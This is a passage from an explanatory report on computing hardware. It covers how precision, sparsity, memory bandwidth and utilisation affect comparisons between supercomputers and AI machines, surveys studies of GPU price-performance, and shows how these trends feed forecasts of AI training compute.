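Dongarra, one of the TOP500's compilers, also compares two older machines. Japan's Fugaku has about four times the peak speed of China's Sunway TaihuLight and about four and a half times its LINPACK score. On HPCG, Fugaku is 35 times as fast, because it reached 2.8 percent of its peak and TaihuLight reached only 0.3 percent. Comparing the two by peak speed would therefore understate Fugaku's lead by a factor of more than eight for work limited by memory.

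### How large the errors are

Differences in numerical precision cause the largest errors when comparing supercomputers with AI machines. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. On many AI chips, however, going from 64 bits to 32 can increase speed by a factor of 16 or more. A chip's 4-bit rating can therefore be more than 100 times its 64-bit rating.

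The gap is widening because AI developers have little use for 64-bit arithmetic. Among Nvidia's fastest data-centre chips, 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell, and the B300 of 2025 has very few 64-bit units. A price series based on LINPACK could show such chips becoming worse value even as training AI models on them becomes cheaper.

Some scientific programs can use lower precision safely. In 2021 a team from Paderborn University used 4,400 GPUs of the Perlmutter supercomputer in California to simulate a protein of the Covid-19 virus at more than 10^18 operations per second, more than ten times the GPUs' 64-bit peak. According to Berkeley Lab, the team broke the calculation into small, independent matrix problems, some of which needed only low precision. It reported the speed in "exaops", which avoided confusion with 64-bit exaFLOP/s.

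Since 2020, Nvidia's main data-centre chips have been able to skip multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. This feature, called sparsity, can double a chip's peak rating. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers with sparsity, twice its speed of 990 without it. The higher rating applies only to a model that its developer has arranged in this pattern, and most large training runs use "dense" arithmetic, which doesn't skip the zeros.

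Limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, can reduce speed by a factor of 35 to more than 300, judging by the HPCG results for Fugaku and TaihuLight. AI training loses far less, because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications that reuse their data. But Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has grown by 68.7 percent a year and their bandwidth by only 29.6 percent. At those rates, chip speed would rise 187-fold in ten years, but bandwidth would rise only 13-fold, and so would the speed of a program limited by it.

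Links between processors are slower still. A LineShine node can exchange 1.6 terabits per second with the rest of the machine, a fortieth of the rate at which it reads its own fast memory. Dongarra reports that LineShine's scientific programs kept an average of 84 percent of their speed per node when they ran on more nodes. A program that screened possible drugs kept only 66 percent when it divided a problem of fixed size among more nodes. These losses also include time that nodes spend waiting for others to finish.

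A program can scale well across a supercomputer's nodes and still use little of their peak performance. A simulation of a human-sized brain ran on 18,432 LineShine nodes with 91 percent efficiency when the problem grew along with the number of nodes. It reached 24 petaFLOP/s, about 1 percent of those nodes' 64-bit peak. The 91 percent compares the program with itself on fewer nodes, so it doesn't measure how much of each node's peak the program used.

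Idle and failed parts usually take a smaller share of peak performance. Fugaku's first LINPACK score came from 96 percent of its nodes. Lux, a new AI supercomputer at Oak Ridge, offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, at most 80 percent of what its more than 500 nodes would provide running nonstop. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Training still ran more than 90 percent of the time because Meta regularly saved the model and restarted from the latest copy.

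In AI training, utilisation reflects the combined effects of memory, links between chips and waiting. Meta reported in 2024 that its chips each achieved 380 to 430 teraFLOP/s in one training run, or 38 to 43 percent of their dense 16-bit peak. This figure includes only the arithmetic that the model's equations require, so calculations repeated to save memory do not raise it. Interruptions reduce output further. A chip that runs 90 percent of the time at 41 percent utilisation delivers about 37 percent of its peak over the whole run.

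### A comparison worked through

How Lux compares with LineShine depends on the number format used. Lux contains more than 4,000 AMD GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its speed as 40 exaFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers, 20 on 8-bit numbers and 0.317 on 64-bit numbers. Lux appears to be 18 times as fast as LineShine when its 4-bit rating is compared with LineShine's LINPACK score of 2.198 exaFLOP/s, but its 64-bit rating is only about one-seventh of that score.

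But the first number is a peak rating and the second is a measurement, and they are for different precisions. Lux scored 0.221 exaFLOP/s on LINPACK (The Vanguard USA, *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*, 2026), so LineShine is ten times as fast for work like LINPACK.

Training an AI model requires another comparison. Sixteen-bit arithmetic is a suitable basis, since both machines can use it and developers have trained many large models with it. Halving Lux's 8-bit rating gives a 16-bit peak of about 10 exaFLOP/s. LineShine's nodes each reach 482 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so the whole machine has a peak of

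22,680 × 4.82 × 10^14 = 1.09 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10.9 exaFLOP/s.

| Basis | Lux (exaFLOP/s) | LineShine (exaFLOP/s) | Faster machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux's 4-bit peak, LineShine's LINPACK score | 40 | 2.198 | Lux, by 18 times |
| LINPACK | 0.221 | 2.198 | LineShine, by 10 times |
| 64-bit peak | 0.317 | 2.736 | LineShine, by 9 times |
| 16-bit peak | about 10 | 10.9 | about equal |

If both machines achieved 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take Lux 2.9 days and LineShine 2.6. If LineShine achieved only 20 percent, it would take 5.3 days. That is plausible because most AI software was written for GPUs, and LineShine's programmers have had to adapt it to an unusual processor. LineShine's 7.92 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP, 72 percent of its 16-bit peak, shows that it can run low-precision arithmetic quickly on a regular problem, but a training run is less regular.

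Lux can also train in 8-bit arithmetic, which would double its peak. LineShine's processors support 8-bit integers but have no listed speed for 8-bit floating-point numbers. For a developer whose model trains well at 8 bits, Lux could be at least twice as fast as LineShine.

### Ratings that mislead

In November 2013, Forbes reported that the Bitcoin network was 256 times as fast as the TOP500 machines combined, at 64 exaFLOP/s. Bitcoin's computers, known as miners, repeatedly calculate a hash, a short code derived from a block of data, until one of them finds a code below a set value. The network was then calculating about 5 × 10^15 hashes per second. Websites that tracked it counted each hash as 12,700 floating-point operations:

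5 × 10^15 × 12,700 = 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 64 exaFLOP/s.

Calculating a Bitcoin hash takes only integer additions and simple bit manipulations, with no floating-point operations. The conversion from hashes to FLOP/s dated from when people mined on graphics cards, which could have done floating-point work instead. By late 2013 most mining took place on specialized chips that could only calculate hashes. Those chips could not have run LINPACK or trained an AI model, so the network's useful rating in FLOP/s was close to zero. Folding@home's "x86" figures also included operations that the hardware never performed, but they described floating-point results that the volunteers' computers did produce.

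In 2024 Nvidia announced the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 GPUs that it described as an exascale computer in a single rack, with a speed of 1.44 exaFLOP/s. That figure is accurate but easy to misread, because it is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. The dense peak is 0.72 exaFLOP/s at 4 bits and 0.18 at 16 bits. At Meta's 41 percent utilisation, the cabinet would deliver about 0.07 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit training, about a twentieth of the advertised figure. Its 64-bit peak is only about 0.003 exaFLOP/s, so matching El Capitan's LINPACK score would take roughly 600 cabinets, even if they all ran at full speed.

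Changing precision partway through a series exaggerates progress in the same way. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, is the claim that the speed of AI chips grows faster than Moore's law would suggest. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the usual evidence for it starts with 16-bit speeds and ends with 4-bit ones, which gives nearly twice the growth rate they find at constant precision. Developers benefit from using fewer bits if their models still work well at the lower precision, but these gains can't continue for long because chips have already reached four bits.

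Other reports omit necessary details. TechNode's *China unveils GPU-free LineShine supercomputer with 2.45 million domestic CPU cores* (2026) credits the machine with up to 1.54 exaFLOP/s on 20,480 nodes but does not specify the precision or the program. The figure is 62 percent of those nodes' 64-bit peak and 16 percent of their 16-bit peak, so it could be a good or poor result depending on the precision used. The core count in the title is also wrong, since TechNode's own figures of 40,960 processors with 304 cores each give 12.45 million.

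### Where peak ratings are useful

Peak ratings work well for comparing similar chips on similar jobs, provided the ratings use the same numerical precision and treat sparsity the same way. If two GPUs both achieve 40 percent of their peak in training, the ratio of their peaks equals the ratio of their delivered speeds.

Del Sozzo and colleagues rely on peak ratings in their study of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 because manufacturers published them throughout that period. No single AI benchmark covers all of it, since the programs people run have changed too much. Separate ratings for arithmetic and memory also let the researchers measure how fast each has improved, whereas a benchmark score would combine the two.

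The errors cancel less completely over long periods. Among Nvidia's best chips, 16-bit speed has grown by about 30 percent a year relative to memory bandwidth, which compounds to a factor of 2.2 in three years and 14 in ten. Unless programmers find ways to fetch less data for each operation, newer chips will sit idle more of the time, and a forecast based on peak speed will overstate how much training they can do.

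## Graphics processors and the disputed slowdown in price-performance

Estimates of how fast graphics processors (GPUs) have gained speed per dollar since about 2006 range from 15 to 78 percent a year. In Nordhaus's data, computing power per dollar grew by 84 to 110 percent a year over the previous two decades. Most researchers conclude that growth has slowed, but their estimates differ because they used different chips, prices and number formats. A minority argue that growth is still accelerating.

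### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Until the early 2000s, engineers could make processors faster by shrinking their transistors, without using more power for the same area of chip. This pattern is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Lecture notes from UMSL, the University of Missouri–St. Louis, give the formula behind it:

power = share of time spent switching × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

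Capacitance is the amount of charge a transistor must take in to change its voltage. Suppose engineers make a transistor 30 percent smaller in every dimension. Its capacitance falls to 0.7 of the old value, and it can run at 0.7 of the old voltage. It also switches faster, so the clock can run 1.43 times as fast. Its power becomes

0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49

of the old value. It also takes up 0.49 of the old area, so twice as many transistors, running 43 percent faster, use the same total power.

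The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) attributes the end of Dennard scaling to two physical limits. Engineers had difficulty lowering the voltage below about one volt, and they could not keep thinning the insulating layer in each transistor because it leaked a significant current once it was less than seven atoms thick. With the voltage fixed, the smaller transistor in the example uses as much power as the old one, so a chip with twice as many transistors needs twice the power. Even if the clock speed stays the same, the new chip needs 43 percent more power than the old one.

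Processors' power consumption had been rising for years before clock speeds stalled. Horowitz (2014) attributes this to designers who lowered voltages less and raised clock speeds more than Dennard's rules required. According to UMSL, heat has limited practical clock speeds to around 4 gigahertz since 2006. In 2004, manufacturers had started putting several processor cores on each chip instead of making one core faster.

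### Why many simple cores helped

A core's speed rises roughly with the square root of its area. A core a quarter the size of a large one therefore runs at about half its speed, and four of them together do about twice as much work as the large one, if the work divides evenly among them. Small cores also save power. *Power challenges may end the multicore era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues) compared Intel and AMD processors made with the same generation of technology. The simplest core, in an Intel Atom, used about 1.9 watts, and the fastest, in an Intel Core i7, used about 31, enough to run sixteen Atom cores.

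GPUs take this approach much further, with thousands of cores that apply the same instruction to different numbers. In Epoch AI's data on AI chips from 2010 to 2023, clock speeds showed no significant change, while the number of cores doubled every 3.4 years. Having many identical cores also makes large chips cheaper to produce, because the company can switch off defective cores and still sell the chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's full H100 design has 18,432 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia sells it with 16,896 or 14,592 working.

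Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues doubted that extra cores could make up for the end of Dennard scaling. They projected that chips would become only 3.7 to 7.9 times as fast on parallel programs between 2008 and 2018, and that by 2018 as much as half of each chip would have to stay switched off to save power. The peak 32-bit speed of GPUs has grown about 20-fold per decade, but this figure is not directly comparable with the projection, which was for measured speed on ordinary programs and assumed a fixed chip size and power budget. Nvidia let the power of its fastest data-centre GPU rise from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

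### The measurements

In 2017, AI Impacts checked whether computing prices were still following their long-run trend. It collected peak 32-bit speeds and launch prices from Wikipedia for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and for Xeon Phi, a similar kind of Intel chip. Reading the trend from a chart, it estimated that the best price-performance available had improved at a rate between threefold in eight years and tenfold in ten, or roughly a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years.

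AI Impacts then checked this against old web pages from Passmark, a benchmarking site that lists the GPUs with the best test scores per dollar. It used the 95th percentile of each list, because the best entries appeared and disappeared in a way that suggested errors. Test scores per dollar grew tenfold every 12 years. The agreement with the Wikipedia data is useful because Passmark scores come from tests on real cards, whereas the Wikipedia speeds are theoretical peaks. Neither series showed growth slowing further between 2011 and 2017.

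Asya Bergal gathered much more price data for AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). She first used launch prices, adjusted for inflation, to track the lowest price of 32-bit performance from late 2007 to January 2020. It fell by 17 percent a year, or tenfold in about 12.5 years, and reached its low of 3 cents per gigaFLOP/s in 2017. AI Impacts offered $20 on Facebook to anyone who could find a cheaper GPU, and nobody claimed it.

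Bergal also collected 38,138 street prices, the prices sellers were charging, for 352 GPUs. After she removed the cheapest 5 percent, the best price for 32-bit speed fell by only 13 percent a year, or tenfold in 17 years. She considered this the better estimate because it is closer to what buyers paid. On the same basis, the price of 16-bit speed fell tenfold in ten years. For 16-bit fused multiply-adds, the combined operation that tensor cores perform, a tenfold fall took about 4.5 years.

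Later authors often cite Bergal's 32-bit result as a doubling time of 4.4 years, a figure from Epoch AI's summary of her work. It equals a tenfold gain every 14.7 years, about halfway between her results for launch and street prices.

In a 2022 study for Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu merged two existing collections into a dataset of 470 GPUs. They left out cards from before 2006, which were not designed for general computing and whose speeds they could not confirm. Speed per dollar seemed to double every 2.07 years for the 26 cards used in AI, compared with 2.46 years for all the cards and 2.95 years for the best-value card of each month. But the 95 percent interval for the AI cards, 1.54 to 3.13 years, includes both other estimates.

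The Median Group, one of Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's two sources, published a doubling time of 1.5 years in 2018. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found problems in those estimates, which the group then corrected.

In 2023, Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos studied 47 chips used in AI for Epoch AI and determined prices for 33 of them. Some, such as Google's TPUs, were available only for rent, so the researchers estimated their prices from cloud rental prices, assuming a 40 percent profit margin for the provider. The amount of 32-bit arithmetic a dollar could buy doubled every 2.1 years, close to the 2022 figure for AI cards.

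Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of the 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs in their 2026 study. Nvidia usually announces no official price for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own prices. Based on these launch prices, 32-bit speed per dollar grew by 31.3 percent a year and 16-bit speed per dollar by 40.8 percent. With sparsity, which lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, the rates were 39.6 and 49.7 percent.

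The table converts all these results to doubling times and annual growth rates. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals, except for the 90 percent interval from Epoch AI's 2023 study. "FMA" stands for fused multiply-adds.

| Study | Chips and prices | Precision | Years | Doubling time in years | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | best value, launch | 32-bit | to 2017 | 3.0 to 4.8 | 15–26% |
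| AI Impacts, 2017 | near-best value, street | Passmark score | to 2017 | 3.7 | 21% |
| AI Impacts (Bergal), 2020 | best value, launch | 32-bit | 2007–2020 | 3.8 | 20% |
| AI Impacts (Bergal), 2020 | near-best value, street | 32-bit | 2011–2020 | 5.1 (4.9–5.4) | 15% |
| AI Impacts (Bergal), 2020 | best value, launch | 16-bit | 2014–2020 | 2.4 | 33% |
| AI Impacts (Bergal), 2020 | near-best value, street | 16-bit | 2015–2020 | 3.0 (2.6–3.3) | 26% |
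| AI Impacts (Bergal), 2020 | best value, launch | 16-bit FMA | 2014–2020 | 1.2 | 78% |
| AI Impacts (Bergal), 2020 | near-best value, street | 16-bit FMA | 2015–2020 | 1.4 (1.2–1.6) | 67% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | all GPUs | 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | best value each month | 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 26% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | GPUs used in AI | 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
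| Epoch AI, 2022 | 91 GPUs with 16-bit ratings | 16-bit | to 2021 | 2.3 (1.7–3.6) | 35% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | AI chips, launch or cloud | 32-bit | 2010–2023 | 2.1 (1.6–2.9) | 39% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, launch | 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.5 | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, launch | 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.0 | 41% |

### Why the results differ

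Numerical precision affects the estimates most. Bergal estimated from street prices that price-performance improved tenfold every 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic and every 4.5 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds. The 16-bit data cover only five years, during which Nvidia introduced tensor cores. Some cards with tensor cores offered about three times as much 16-bit fused multiply-add performance per dollar as earlier cards. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that Bergal's 16-bit estimate was based on only nine data points. Their own 16-bit trend did not differ significantly from their 32-bit trend.

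Switching to a lower-precision number format, such as from 32 bits to 16, gives a one-time gain in performance. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that AI chips ran 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores about eight times as fast, on average, as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Peak speed usually doubles every 2.3 years, so an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' growth rates also include some of these one-off gains. Nvidia's data-centre chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for the earlier part of their 16-bit series. Their 32-bit series includes TF32, a tensor-core format that uses 19 bits. Both choices reflect what a buyer could do with the chips, but a forecaster who extends either trend assumes that Nvidia will keep finding gains as large as those from tensor cores.

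The choice of cards has less effect on the measured trend. In Epoch AI's 2022 data, speed per dollar improved by 26 percent a year for the best-value cards and by 33 percent for all cards. Data-centre GPUs gained speed much faster than ordinary ones, at 51 percent a year for 32-bit arithmetic, but their launch prices also rose by 15 percent a year, so their speed per dollar grew at almost the same rate as in Epoch AI's broader sample.

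Launch prices imply a tenfold gain in 32-bit price-performance every 12.5 years, while street prices imply one every 17 years. Starting the launch-price series in 2011, when the street-price series begins, lengthens its figure to 13.5 years. Bergal could not fully explain the remaining gap. Part of the reason may be that the best street price in early 2011 was already somewhat lower than the best launch price, so it had less far to fall.

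Cryptocurrency mining explains little of the slow growth. Miners bought so many GPUs in 2017 that street prices rose, but ending the 32-bit series in 2016 shortens the time for a tenfold gain only from 17 years to 16. For 16-bit speed, Bergal's article gives a drop from ten years to eight. The eight-year estimate covers two years of data and contains an error, since the article also gives an annual price fall of 14 percent, and at that rate a tenfold fall would take 15 years.

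Bergal adjusted for inflation and Del Sozzo and colleagues did not, but the effect is small. Consumer prices rose by about 2.5 percent a year over the period Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, so their inflation-adjusted rates would be about 35 percent for 32-bit and 44 percent for 16-bit.

For work limited by memory, the slowdown is much worse. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew by 7.8 percent a year. Over ten years that is a twofold gain, compared with 15-fold for 32-bit arithmetic and 31-fold for 16-bit.

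By nearly every measure, computing per dollar has grown more slowly on GPUs than it did on the computers of 1985 to 2006. The best-supported growth rates for the chips used in AI are 30 to 45 percent a year. The table's lower rates, 15 to 26 percent, mostly describe the cheapest 32-bit arithmetic on gaming cards, which few AI developers now use for training.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

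*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum essay from 2023, argues that all such studies cover too short a period. It starts from Kurzweil's logarithmic chart of computing per dollar since 1900. Steady exponential growth would form a straight line on this chart, but the points curve upwards. Each technology, from mechanical calculators to GPUs, improves slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off, and so far a new one has always taken over. Someone studying only GPUs could therefore mistake the levelling off of one technology for a lasting slowdown.

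The essay fits a curve to the chart by eye and finds that the doubling time is currently 0.93 years and shrinking. Extending the curve gives roughly a thousandfold improvement between 2023 and 2030, compared with about tenfold from ordinary exponential growth. The essay does not identify which technology would deliver this improvement.

Its newest data point supports the slower trend. AMD's RX 7600, a gaming card released in 2023, was rated at 21.4 teraFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers and cost $270, or about 1.3 cents per gigaFLOP/s. Bergal's record from 2017 was 3 cents. After inflation, price-performance had improved not quite threefold in about six years, while doubling every year would have improved it 64-fold. At the slower rate, a tenfold improvement takes roughly 13 years, which is within the range that AI Impacts estimated in 2017.

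The card can still appear to fit Kurzweil's curve because the chart covers a very wide range. AI Impacts pointed out in 2017 that data wrong by a factor of ten can still be useful for a trend of many orders of magnitude, but not for judging the last five years.

A reader of the essay who had designed chips found that progress had been slowing for longer. In Wikipedia's table of computing prices, performance per dollar rose a hundredfold in the six years to 2003, again in the nine years to 2012, and again in the eleven years to 2023. The doubling time lengthened from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7, whereas the essay's curve requires it to shrink. The table is unreliable, but the essay's author produced no better series showing the opposite.

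Prices since 2023 are also evidence for ordinary exponential growth. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar for AI chips rises 49 percent a year, which is 3.3-fold in three years. A constant doubling time of 0.93 years would give a more than ninefold rise over the same period.

Other readers objected that transistors can't become smaller than atoms and that erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The essay's author replied that chips could get cheaper even if they stopped getting faster. Nvidia has room to cut prices. In its financial year to January 2024, it made an operating profit of $33 billion on revenue of $61 billion, so selling the same chips at break-even would have given buyers about 2.2 times as much computing per dollar. But that gain could happen only once, and it is small compared with a factor of a thousand. AMD, which makes the RX 7600, had much less room to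 cut prices, with an operating profit of $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion in 2023.

The warning about short periods is still sound. In Nordhaus's data, the slowest decade since 1945 came just before the fastest, and someone who tracked only 32-bit speeds after 2017 would have missed the gains from tensor cores. These examples are a reason for forecasts to allow for sudden jumps, but they don't show that jumps will happen more often over time.

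### Whether transistors are still getting cheaper

The cost of making a transistor depends on the price of a processed wafer, the disc of silicon from which a manufacturer cuts chips:

cost per transistor = wafer price / (working chips per wafer × transistors per chip)

Each new manufacturing process fits more transistors into the same area, but its wafers also tend to cost more. If a process fits 60 percent more transistors and its wafers cost 60 percent more, a transistor costs the same as before. Manufacturers rarely publish these figures, so the public evidence on cost per transistor is indirect.

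The price per transistor can be roughly estimated from the number of transistors on AI chips and the chips' prices. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that the number of transistors doubled every 2.9 years, or grew by 27 percent a year. Launch prices rose by 14.8 percent a year for all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and by 22.7 percent for the fastest model of each year, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. These rates imply that the price per transistor fell by about 10 percent a year across the whole range, but by only 3 or 4 percent for the fastest chips. Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's trend, the fall for the fastest chips could be anywhere from zero to 7 percent. Adjusting for inflation would make each fall about 2 percentage points larger. By comparison, when the number of transistors doubled every two years and chip prices stayed the same, the price per transistor fell by 29 percent a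 year.

These estimates have large errors, because the two studies cover different chips and years. The launch price also includes the chip's memory and Nvidia's profit. If Nvidia's profit margins have widened, the cost of making a transistor has fallen faster than its price.

Adding transistors has also become harder. The machines that print circuits can't make a single piece of silicon larger than about 858 square millimetres, and the largest AI chips have reached that limit. Nvidia's recent Blackwell GPUs join two pieces, which raises the number of transistors per GPU but doesn't make each transistor cheaper, except for any savings from smaller pieces having fewer defects.

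About half of the growth in the 16-bit speed of AI chips has come from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs grew by 62 percent a year, so if their transistor counts grew by 27 percent a year, speed per transistor grew by about 28 percent. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores, Epoch AI's figures imply that speed per transistor grew by only about 6 percent a year, so most of the growth in speed came from adding transistors. If designers stopped increasing speed per transistor and the price per transistor kept falling by 10 percent a year, computing per dollar would grow by about 11 percent a year and take about 23 years to rise tenfold.

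## Turning price trends into forecasts of training compute

A forecast of training compute multiplies the money a developer will spend by the number of operations a dollar will buy. The number of operations per dollar comes from price trends like those for GPUs, but the result depends at least as much on the assumed spending. Forecasts and trends from 2018 to 2022, when extended to 2025, give training runs that differ in size by a factor of nearly 100,000.

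### Dollars and operations

The calculation has two steps:

training compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar

operations per dollar = peak FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × seconds of use

The seconds of use are the time over which the forecaster spreads the price of the hardware. Suppose a chip offers a peak of 20 gigaFLOP/s per dollar, runs at a third of its peak and lasts two years, or 6.3 × 10^7 seconds. A dollar then buys

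2 × 10^10 × 1/3 × 6.3 × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP,

and $100 million buys 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The number of seconds in the calculation depends on what the spending figure covers. If the $100 million is the purchase price of the chips and training takes three months, the run uses only an eighth of the chips' two-year life and gets an eighth of the compute they could supply in that time. Forecasters who count purchase prices therefore also have to forecast how long training runs will last.

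Because the terms multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add:

growth of training compute = growth of spending + growth of operations per dollar

Doublings per year are a convenient unit for these forecasts because the growth rates of spending and operations per dollar can be added. If spending doubles every two years (0.5 doublings a year) and operations per dollar double every 2.5 years (0.4 a year), training compute grows by 0.9 doublings a year and doubles about every 1.1 years.

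Utilisation can't exceed 100 percent, so lasting growth in operations per dollar has to come from price-performance. Raising utilisation from a third to a half gives a one-time 1.5-fold increase in compute, about the same as a year and a half of growth in price-performance that doubles every 2.5 years.

### Which input matters most

Published doubling times for GPU price-performance include 2.1, 2.5 and 4.4 years. The table combines each with three assumptions about spending growth. The fastest, 2.5-fold a year, is the recent rate that Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, took from Epoch AI's data.

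| Spending on the largest run | Price-performance doubles every | Gain in training compute over 10 years | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.1 years | 27-fold | 21 years |
| Fixed | 2.5 years | 16-fold | 25 years |
| Fixed | 4.4 years | 5-fold | 44 years |
| Doubles every 2 years | 2.1 years | 870-fold | 10.2 years |
| Doubles every 2 years | 2.5 years | 510-fold | 11.1 years |
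| Doubles every 2 years | 4.4 years | 155-fold | 13.7 years |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.1 years | 260,000-fold | 5.5 years |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 years | 150,000-fold | 5.8 years |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 4.4 years | 46,000-fold | 6.4 years |

If the budget is fixed, the choice of price trend changes the forecast date of a thousandfold increase in training compute by 23 years. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year, the same choice changes the date by less than one year, because rising spending then accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute.

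No budget can grow that fast for long. If the cost of a training run started at $400 million and grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $3.8 trillion after ten years. When spending levels off, growth in training compute falls to the rates in the first three rows of the table. A forecast for the next five years therefore depends mainly on spending, while one for the next forty depends heavily on the price trend.

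### "AI and Compute"

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, usually known as "AI and Compute", which estimated how much compute developers had used to train well-known AI systems since 2012. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play the board game Go. That is a doubling every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, and that figure appears in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) and in some early replies.

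OpenAI had two ways of estimating a run. If a paper described the model fully, OpenAI counted the operations needed for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33 percent. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 teraFLOP/s each, which gives

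2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 4.75 × 10^5 seconds × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

Counting operations gave an estimate of 4.7 × 10^17. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is enough to measure a 300,000-fold trend.

Cheaper computing explains little of this growth. At the rate Epoch AI found for GPUs used in AI, 32-bit speed per dollar rose less than sixfold over the period. Even if the move to 16-bit arithmetic added another factor of eight, a factor of more than 6,000 remains, which had to come from bigger budgets and from using chips longer or more fully. OpenAI also attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

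OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, because the largest training runs used hardware that had cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

### Carey, Garfinkel and CSET

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when the growth in training compute would become unaffordable. Training compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, while the price of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. He set the upper limit for a government project at 1 percent of US GDP, or $200 billion, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project reached. Costs would reach that limit in five or six years, and a private company's limit of $20 billion in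 about 3.5 to 4.5 years.

New hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper, on top of the normal fall in prices, would extend the trend in training compute by only three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most.

In his footnotes, Carey mistakes 0.97 years per factor of ten for 0.97 factors of ten per year. With the correct rates, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and reach $200 billion after 4.5 to 5.5 years, so the money would run out slightly sooner than he thought.

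Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later projected the cost of continuing the trend, assuming that training compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months and that the price of computing would stay constant. On these assumptions, the cost of an experiment would rise from Carey's $10 million to about $20 trillion, the whole of US GDP, in six years. Prices do fall, so this overstates the cost, but the trend still could not continue for long. If prices fell tenfold every four years, the cost would reach the same level in just under eight years.

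OpenAI had presented its data as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel, in another guest post for AI Impacts, replied that the data could easily support the opposite conclusion. If the achievements of 2012 to 2018 required a 300,000-fold increase in compute, and budgets can't grow that much again, progress should slow down. Both arguments depend on compute driving progress, but they differ on how long compute can keep growing.

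The trend ended much sooner than Carey's limits required. alexlyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found that growth had slowed at around the time OpenAI published it. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero had used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in June 2020, used about 10^23 FLOP. On the trend, it would have used nearly 700 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million at cloud prices, according to Pilz and colleagues, so the trend broke while the largest runs still cost millions of dollars rather than billions, because developers chose not to spend more even though they could have afforded much more.

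### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed forecast of this kind in 2020. She asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with AXRP, she defined this more precisely as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numerical estimates were still very much in flux.

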